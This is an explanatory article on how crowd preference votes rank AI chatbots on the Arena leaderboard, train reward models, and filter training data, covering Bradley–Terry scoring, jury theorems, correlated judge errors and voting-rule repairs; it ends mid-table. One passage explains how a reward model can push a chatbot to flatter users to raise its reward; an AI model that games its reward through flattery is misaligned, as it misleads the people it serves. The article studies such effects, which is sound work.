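# How popularity and crowd votes shape the ranking of AI outputs and the choice of training data

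## How a vote becomes a rank or a training example

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on vast amounts of text. Much of what people ask chatbots can't be checked against an answer key, so developers and researchers often ask a person which of two answers they like better. That choice is a preference vote. Developers and researchers use these votes to rank models on public leaderboards and to teach models what people like. An older kind of vote, the upvotes, stars and links that people leave around the web, helps developers decide which text a new model learns from.

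All of these uses treat popularity as a proxy for quality. How well it reflects quality depends a good deal on who voted, what they voted on, and what they could see when they voted.

### One vote on Arena

The best-known site for preference votes is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built it, describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question or request, and the site picks two models to answer side by side. The visitor reads both answers, continues the conversation if neither is clearly ahead, and then votes for the better one, calls a tie or rejects the pair with a "both are bad" button. Only after the vote does the site show the models' names.

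The site asks voters for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale. It hides the models' names so that reputation doesn't influence the vote, and Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which a model's or company's name appeared. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can currently also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes never count toward the public ranking.

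A conference poster by Chiang and colleagues shows a user choosing between two answers. Answer A misinterprets the question, while answer B is correct and well organised. The user could tell which answer was correct and voted for B. But the record shows only that B won, and it would be the same if the user had missed the error in A and simply liked B's layout.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into surprise two-model battles in March 2026 and began counting those votes too on 12 May. These battles had longer and harder prompts, but their votes had two biases. Voters tended to prefer the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

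### From votes to scores

Votes have to be converted into a ranking because no model is compared with every other model equally often. The site launched with Elo ratings, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group behind the site. Elo is a chess rating system that adjusts both players' ratings after every result. Chiang and colleagues later replaced it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that they judged better for statistical estimation. The model fits all the votes at once, so their order no longer affects the ratings.

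The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single score, s. On the chess-like scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

The formula uses only the gap between two models' scores. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Every 400 points of gap multiplies the odds by ten, so a model 400 points ahead should win ten battles for every one it loses. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood.

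In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, from votes up to January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of the time against an older GPT-4, which corresponds to a gap of about 131 points. The older GPT-4 won 80% of the time against Mistral 7B, a small open model, for a gap of about 241. The sum of the two gaps gives a prediction that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mistral 7B about 89% of the time, and it won 90% of their 144 direct battles. In the same way, the method can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly by using their results against shared opponents.

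The fit is sometimes looser. The older GPT-4 and Mistral Medium split their battles evenly, but one beat the small model Llama 2 7B 70% of the time and the other 60%. The 60% figure comes from only 40 battles, so luck alone can move it by 15 percentage points either way.

Chiang and colleagues therefore had Arena show closely matched pairs of models more often, because those pairs take the most votes to separate. They gave each vote less weight the more often the site served that pair, so that frequent pairings would not dominate the scores. The scoring formula can also easily include extra terms, such as the corrections for left-hand position and shared company, and style control, which estimates what a model's score would be if answers did not differ in length and formatting.

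### What a gap in the ranking means

A small gap in score means a very small difference in how often people prefer one model to another. The last column below shows roughly how many direct votes between two models, excluding ties, it would take to distinguish their results from an even split at the usual 95% standard.

| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher model wins | Direct votes needed to tell them apart |
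|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | about 4,600 |
| 25 points | 54% | about 750 |
| 100 points | 64% | about 50 |

In practice, two models need not meet 4,600 times, because battles against shared opponents also help compare them. Still, neighbours on the leaderboard often have scores too close for the votes to separate, so Arena computes a 95% confidence interval for each score. If the votes could be collected over and over, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true score, meaning the score that unlimited votes from the same sort of visitors on the same sort of prompts would produce. The interval accounts only for chance in which votes were collected. If the visitors share a mistaken belief, more votes will only narrow the interval around a score that includes the mistake.

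Since November 2025 Arena has listed a "rank spread" beside each model's plain rank. The best rank a model could hold is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose a model scores 1,512, with an interval from 1,506 to 1,518. One rival's interval lies entirely above that, at 1,522 to 1,532. Two more overlap it, at 1,515 to 1,525 and 1,503 to 1,511, and all the others lie entirely below it. The model's rank spread is then 2 to 4, and its plain rank of third is only the best single guess. The ranking in the 2024 paper used only the best possible rank, so it was unlikely to place a model too low but could well place one too high.

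Models near the top of the board are closely matched. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 1,527. The leader should win about 51% of its battles against the second-place model, which was 7 points behind, and only about 55% against the fifteenth, which scored 1,493. The gaps become substantial further down the board, and the leader should win 78% of its battles against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that scored 1,305.

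### Votes that train a chatbot

Leaderboards use votes to grade finished models. Developers can also use the same kind of vote to train a model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers first collect many prompts, each with two answers and a person's choice between them. On these they train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward r. Its usual training target is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now applied to single answers and written with the constant e:

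P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_1 − r_2)))

If the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, it predicts that 73% of people would choose the first. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers can also train the reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but each click rates a single answer, so the model learns to predict the chance of a thumbs-up instead of which of two answers people would choose.

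Next the chatbot writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scored high. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. They need it because the reward model has learned from people's verdicts on a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation.)

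The reward model uses a limited number of votes to score an unlimited number of answers, so it can amplify a slight preference among voters. If people choose the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time, other things equal, the more flattering chatbot gains about 35 points on a leaderboard. In training, the reward model adds a small bonus for flattery, and the algorithm can then increase the reward by making every answer more flattering.

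Arena's votes help train models as well as rank them. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some user feedback with model developers to help them build better models. Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, has also published sets of votes for anyone to use. The example code released with its ranking software loads one whose title gives its size as 140,000. Companies that run chatbots also collect their own votes through the thumb buttons under each reply.

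### Votes that choose what a model reads

A language model first learns from a body of text and code too large for anyone to read in full. A popularity filter is an easier way to choose what to include. It can keep a web page if Reddit posts linking to it earned at least a few points of karma (upvotes minus downvotes), a comment if enough people liked it, or a software project if enough programmers starred it.

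Unlike Arena's voters, the people who cast these votes were not comparing two texts, and most had no idea that they were selecting training data. They may have upvoted a link for its headline, its joke or its cause. Vote totals also depend on how many people saw the item. If 1% of 10,000 readers upvote one comment and 20% of 200 readers upvote another, the first gets 100 votes and the second gets 40. A filter set at 50 votes would keep only the first, even though a much smaller share of its readers upvoted it.

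### Three meanings of "popular"

The word "popular" therefore covers several different facts about an output, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

An Arena score records how an answer or model does in blind comparisons, where people see it next to a rival and choose between them without knowing where either came from. More comparisons make the score more certain but do not by themselves raise it.

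Karma, stars and likes are vote totals, so they depend on how many people saw something and for how long, as well as how much people liked it.

Visible popularity means that people can see an output's high vote total before they make up their own minds. It is a fact about the voter's situation more than about the output, and it can produce more votes if people treat a high total as a reason to click. Arena keeps it out of individual votes by hiding the models' names. Popularity becomes visible again on the public leaderboard, where people choosing a chatbot for work or study can see which one ranks first.

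### When preference is the right thing to measure

Judging whether a popular output is also a good one requires an independent measure of quality, one that does not rest on popular preference, such as a fact check, a mathematics test with known answers, a test of whether a program runs, or an expert's verdict with reasons. Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations into those that compare outputs with a ground truth and those that measure human preference, and they put Arena in the second group. The Next Web (2026) likewise reported that Arena measures whether people prefer an answer, not whether the answer is factually correct.

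Votes are a suitable measure when the task is a matter of preference. Making a condolence letter warmer or a wedding toast funnier has no correct answer beyond readers' reactions, so a model that most people prefer for such work is better at it. Chiang and colleagues add a practical argument: for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or sometimes impossible to establish, and fixed tests lose their value once the questions leak into training data. Fresh prompts from real users avoid both problems. They go further on their poster, where they call human satisfaction the ultimate measure.

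That last step is harder to accept because a person who asks about a drug dose, a legal deadline or a bug wants the right answer, but will be satisfied with a wrong one until they discover the error. Most requests combine something the person can judge with something they can't, and a single vote covers both. Someone who asks for a friendly explanation of a tax rule can tell whether it is friendly, but usually can't tell whether it is correct, because they asked in order to learn the rule.

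### What now depends on the votes

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on the site in January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that the total had passed 82 million votes by the end of June 2026, with more than 10 million visitors a month. The public text ranking of November 2026 uses far fewer votes, 9.2 million. Images, video and web development have separate rankings, and votes cast while the models' names are visible don't count toward any ranking.

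LMArena became a company in 2025 and that September began selling a service called AI Evaluations. In its launch announcement, it offered AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. According to the market-research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts their tests use, so the company earns more when developers test more. Some of those tests are of models that the public knows only by a codename. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualized revenue had more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, to $100 million. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the financial site HedgeCo.

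Much larger sums depend indirectly on the ranking. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, observed that people were using Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. LMArena told its users in June 2025 that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. The company sells evaluations to some of the same developers whose products it ranks. It has promised to apply the same method to every model, whether or not the developer is a paying customer, and to keep a sizable share of its battles for models that are already public or open source.

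## What mathematics says a count of votes can recover

Anyone who relies on a ranking by votes assumes that many people's choices are better evidence than one person's. The oldest mathematical argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the right one. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the chance that the majority is right rises as voters are added (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

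With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. So if voters are slightly more likely to choose a confident wrong answer than a hesitant right one, the wrong answer will rank first almost every time with enough votes.

If neither answer was likelier at the outset, the odds that the majority is right depend on the winning margin, not the turnout. These odds are (p/(1 − p))^m, where p is each voter's chance of being right and m is the margin in votes. At p = 60%, a 51–50 result is right 60% of the time, no better than asking one person. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The panel's majority is right 93.8% of the time overall,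 but only 84.5% when the vote splits 8–6.

### When voters share their mistakes

Independence is the premise that usually fails. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts, methods and distractions as common causes that push many voters the same way. Arena's visitors can't see one another's votes, which rules out the herding that later experiments test, but thousands of them may have read the same false claim.

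A small change to the 60% example shows how much this matters. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but something misleads everyone on the remaining quarter, so each voter is right only 30% of the time there. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority of 101 voters is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. A million voters would do no better. The margin doesn't show which questions are misleading, because the vote splits about 70–30 in both cases.

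No description of this crowd satisfies both of Condorcet's premises. On the misleading questions, the voters err independently but do worse than a coin toss. They do better than a coin toss across all questions, but then their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and says it is likely to arise in nearly all realistic decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The example fits this theorem, since one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64% of the time, and no crowd of any size is right more than 75% of the time.

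Survey statisticians have a formula for how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then n voters estimate an average about as precisely as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many voters join, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Researchers have measured ρ for panels of language models that act as judges, using items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% predicted if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5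 independent ones. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

Choosing better judges doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. None of these figures applies to human voters, and a comparable figure can't be calculated for most Arena prompts because they have no recorded right answer.

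### One model voting with itself

Errors are shared most when all the votes come from one model. Developers often run a model many times on a hard question and return its most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. The answers vary because the model samples its words partly at random, but they all reflect the same training and the same misconceptions.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that such a vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the vote is almost certain to be right with enough runs. If one wrong answer instead comes up 35% of the time, the vote is almost certain to be wrong, and a single run, which is right 30% of the time, would do better.

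Bay and Yearick measured this using released records of 256 attempts by a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised that to 45%, with almost no improvement after 64 attempts. Yet for 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was right. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so voting helped mostly because the wrong answers were split, which let the correct answer win without a majority.

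Multiple-choice questions give wrong answers fewer options to spread across. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer than the losses but larger.

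High agreement among runs did not reliably mean that the answer was correct. When at least three-quarters of a model's runs agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's result is weaker evidence because its single-run accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

These are old, small models that don't reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. This made errors harder to outvote, but reasoning also made them rarer: the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the main mathematics benchmark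 the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with reasoning on or off.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but those they make can be just as consistent. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about nine times in ten. Of their errors, 60% came with at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

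Giving confident answers more weight doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also be confident in a misconception. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight model set-ups and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat the plain vote.

### Voters who want different things

The jury theorem applies only when there is a right answer. Many requests to a chatbot have none, so the votes have to combine different tastes and needs. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A, and 40 people each gain 3 from answer B. If everyone votes for the answer that helps them, A wins 60–40, even though A provides 60 units of benefit in total and B provides 120.

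The vote picks the wrong answer here because it records which answer each person chose but not how much the choice mattered. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use, some of that information survives because people choose less consistently when they care less. Someone who gains 1 from A picks it 73% of the time, while someone who gains 3 from B picks it 95% of the time. B then gets 54% of the votes and wins. But if people respond twice as strongly to the same differences, B gets 47% and loses. The total reflects how much voters care only through their inconsistency, so more careful voters can make it a worse guide to welfare.

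Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the customer's income "hidden context" because it affects the vote but is not an input to the reward model.

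They then prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such mixed votes ranks the options by their Borda count, provided all pairs are compared equally often and there are plenty of votes. The Borda count, a voting rule from Condorcet's time, scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. A developer who fits one set of scores to everybody's choices is therefore in effect holding a Borda election, whether or not they meant to.

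Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Borda count ranks options in the same order as average benefit when people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every option. That condition fails for the Pell Grant, where one group has far more at stake on one option than on others. In general, a Borda count gives too little weight to very strong gains and losses. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be a safeguard, because a rule that gave strong feelings their full weight could let a few extremists decide the result.

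Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always choose the option they prefer, no method can correctly rank options by average benefit in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. In the 60–40 example, the votes would be the same whether B's supporters gained 1, 3 or 300.

### How far the winner can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can get when people's choices are random in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. They measure each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and use a number β for how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers,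 in the population where this ratio is largest.

If each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may choose an answer with only 40% of the achievable benefit. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets the full benefit from one special answer, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They size the groups so that every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The special answer does more good on average, but no method can identify it from the vote totals.

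The standard Bradley–Terry fit has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 at β = 5, and that for large β it can be about twice the best method's. Training a chatbot on these scores can make the distortion grow exponentially with β, because developers limit how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point. With that limit, the chatbot may have to choose between two answers that people rarely compared with each other, using scores that come mostly from comparisons with a third answer.

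Since Arena fits the same kind of statistical model, Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to its ranking. The top-ranked model could serve the average user several times worse than another model on the list. They add that the ranking depends on which pairs the site shows, and that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. These are all worst cases, not estimates of how far the actual ranking is from average benefit.

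### How a near-copy changes the winner

A Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the contest. Suppose three voters prefer answer A and two prefer answer B. A wins, and would be 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. If C, a weaker copy of B, is then added, the first three voters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but with two points for each first place and one for each second, B now beats A by 7 points to 6.

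| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–0 |

A still beats each rival, but B now has seven wins in all and A has six. With all pairs compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, 53 points ahead of A. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A wins 60% of the votes between them. Adding a worse version of B to the comparison raised B's score by 123 points relative to A's.

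Chiang and colleagues' correction for pairs that Arena shows more often doesn't prevent this, because all pairs in this example are already shown equally often. A company that enters several variants of one model could benefit in the same way, and the leaderboard audits examine whether any company has.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the same problem in reward models. They call a method robust if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any answer's score, and they prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust. Their fix weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Two near-copies split the region that one would have had alone, so together they count for little more than one answer.

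In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of voter, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest on the original data, but scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores both times. Because the voters were simulated and the copies were deliberate, the test can't show how often near-copies change the scores in real training data.

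The weighting wouldn't make A win in the five-voter example either. If A gets half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B's lead shrinks from 53 points to about 18. The guarantee covers copies so similar that voters split almost evenly between them, and here all five voters prefer B to C.

Another approach starts from rules that any fair method should satisfy, which voting theorists call axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) singles out two from earlier work. Under Pareto optimality, an answer that everyone prefers to another must rank above it. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking. Most of the five voters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, so a Bradley–Terry fit that returns B, A, C breaks the second axiom.

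Pareto optimality is guaranteed as long as every answer can have its own score. But a reward model calculates scores from features of the text, which restricts the rankings it can produce. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and shows that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of related methods fail basic axioms in this case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that breaks both axioms less often than the standard fit. The method works only for weighted sums, and no one yet knows how to run it efficiently on large sets of answers.

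### Repairs and what they cost

The least disruptive repair is to extend the Bradley–Terry model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, using 1.37 million Arena comparisons of 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons. Chiang and colleagues had counted a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues instead estimate how likely each pair is to tie, and allow the performances of different chatbots to be correlated. Earlier statistical models of ties had missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%, and the new model cut that error about a hundredfold. The top-ranked chatbots kept their places, while those lower down moved more.

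The drawback is a more complicated model with many more numbers to estimate. Although it describes the votes more accurately, it uses no new information, so it can't recover how much a choice mattered or correct a belief that most voters share.

Some other voting rules handle copies better than the Borda count does. Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head results from most lopsided to closest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The Schulze method compares chains of head-to-head wins. Both put A first in the five-voter example, with or without C. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that copies can distort Elo ratings but can't change the winner under Ranked Pairs. Maximal Lotteries picks the mix of options that no other option beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this rule and Nash learning from human feedback, a training method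 built on it, both achieve the lowest possible distortion, D.

| Method | Winner with A and B | Winner after C joins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A | B | Copies can change the order |
| Bradley–Terry with weights for similarity | A | B, by less | Needs a measure of how alike two answers are |
| Ranked Pairs or Schulze | A | A | Needs reliable results for each pair |
| Maximal Lotteries | A | A | The result can be a random mix instead of a ranking |

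Measuring every pair of models reliably would take a very large number of votes. The 427 models on Arena's November list form about 91,000 pairs, so its 9.2 million votes would come to roughly 100 per pair if spread evenly. That is enough to detect a gap of 100 points but far too few for a gap of 10. Bradley–Terry scores need far fewer direct votes because they also use results against shared opponents, but this also means that results involving C can change how A compares with B.

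Voting rules protect against copied candidates, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they don't protect against copied prompts, since an election is supposed to change when more people vote the same way. If thousands of visitors ask nearly the same riddle, models that are good at riddles rise in the ranking. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) treats Arena as a three-player game between two models and a prompt, and proposes a rating that doesn't change when any of them is copied. This also has a drawback, because a hundred near-identical prompts may be spam or may come from a hundred people with the same need, and the rating discounts the repeats either way.

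In the 60–40 example, which has only two answers, A wins under all of these rules when everyone votes consistently. To find out that B does more good, someone has to ask people how much each answer helps. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such ratings recovers the average benefit if the ratings are accurate. But strangers don't share a rating scale, and people who want their side to win have a reason to exaggerate.

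A reward model can at least flag the answers on which people may disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

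### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the system on the social network X that adds corrections to posts, changes what counts as winning. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful or not, and X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. This is known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's earlier name. It predicts each rating as

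rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being given them in advance. Whether it shows a note depends mainly on the helpfulness term, which is the part of the note's ratings that viewpoint can't account for.

Suppose 80% of the raters are on one side of a dispute. All of them mark the first note helpful, and nobody on the other side does. A second note gets 70% approval from each side. A plain count ranks the first note higher, 80% to 70%. A simplified version of the formula, with the two viewpoints at +1 and −1 and the other terms at zero, gives the first note a helpfulness of 0.5 and the second 0.7, so it ranks the second higher.

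The jury theorem gives a reason to trust this kind of agreement more. People who usually disagree probably share fewer sources of error, so their agreement is closer to that of independent voters. But bridging doesn't filter out a mistake that both sides make, and a true correction that one side refuses to accept may never appear. Bridging also doesn't measure how much a note helps people. A note about the Pell Grant that mattered a great deal to poorer students would still need the approval of people who had no use for it.

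The Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground, used the Schulze method to choose between AI-written statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with more than 5,000 participants in the UK. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group's views. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combined those rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system produced a revised one in the same way.

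Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. The study compared the whole system with human mediators, so it can't show how much the voting rule contributed. It also measured whether people endorsed a statement. Endorsement is the right test for a text meant to represent their views, but it is little evidence of whether the text's factual claims were true.

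## What millions of recorded votes show about the voters

Researchers have used Arena's records of real votes to study whether voters favour long answers, whether their standards change, and how many votes keep a model in first place. Because people had already cast these votes, the researchers couldn't change what voters saw and measure the effect.

The site picks the two models at random, as an experiment would, so one model can't win more often just because friendlier people chose to use it. But the site doesn't randomize the length of an answer, the subject of a prompt or who comes back to vote again. If longer answers win more often, voters may like length, or better answers may tend to be longer. Researchers can use the records to establish that a pattern exists and that it persists when the same models are compared again, but usually not to determine its cause.

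### Who votes and what they ask

Arena describes its voters only in general terms, as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of about 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log identifies voters only by a code made from a network address, so two people in one office may share a code and one person may have several. It contains 491,867 codes, with an average of fewer than four votes each. But the busiest 1% of codes account for 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, an average of somewhere between 55 and 70 votes per code, compared with two or three for the rest.

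LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers prompts from April to July 2025. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, classing 37% as hard, 26% as involving code, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English, compared with 77% in the data up to January 2024 that Chiang and colleagues analysed. Of all the prompts, 5.5% met the stricter standard of specificity and depth of reasoning that Arena uses for its expert ranking.

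These shares depend partly on how the prompts are sorted. The share of prompts in the "instruction following" category fell sharply in 2025, mostly because LMArena had switched to a different model to label them. In a test of the two models, only 57% of the prompts that the old one put in that category belonged there, compared with 89% for the new one.

About 70% of votes were the first in their session. If a visitor continues after voting, the site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, though less so when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in first rounds. A model's score therefore depends on both what visitors ask and how many stay to ask follow-up questions.

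Arena also decides which votes to count. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, and since September 2025 it has dropped voters whose choices look statistically abnormal. Outsiders can only partly check this work because Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits it to publishing only a fraction of its data.

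### How style control works

In 2024, some users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to measure how much of the difference in rank came from length and formatting.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit explains each vote by the scores of the two models and nothing else. Style control adds four more facts about each battle: how the two answers differed in length, headings, lists and bold text. LMSYS measures each difference as a share of the total:

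difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An answer of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text) is very different from one of 40, while 500 and 520 are almost the same, and the division reflects this. LMSYS then puts the four differences on a common scale and fits

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

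The computer estimates the models' scores and the four coefficients, γ₁ to γ₄, together. Because each model has its own score, γ₁ mostly reflects whether a model wins more often in battles where it writes more than usual for that matchup.

The table gives the coefficients. The third column converts each one into points on Arena's scale for an answer that leads its rival on that feature by one standard deviation, a typical difference.

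| Feature | Coefficient, all four fitted together | Worth in Arena points | Coefficient when length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length matters most by far. A typical length advantage turns an even battle into a 56–44 one. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the fit includes length, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

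Suppose one model leads another by 20 points, but its answers are usually one standard deviation longer. The extra length alone would add 43 points, so after adjusting for length, the model would be about 23 points behind.

LMSYS published the ranks before and after. Several models could share a rank, because it counted only the rivals that were clearly better.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
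|---|---|---|---|---|
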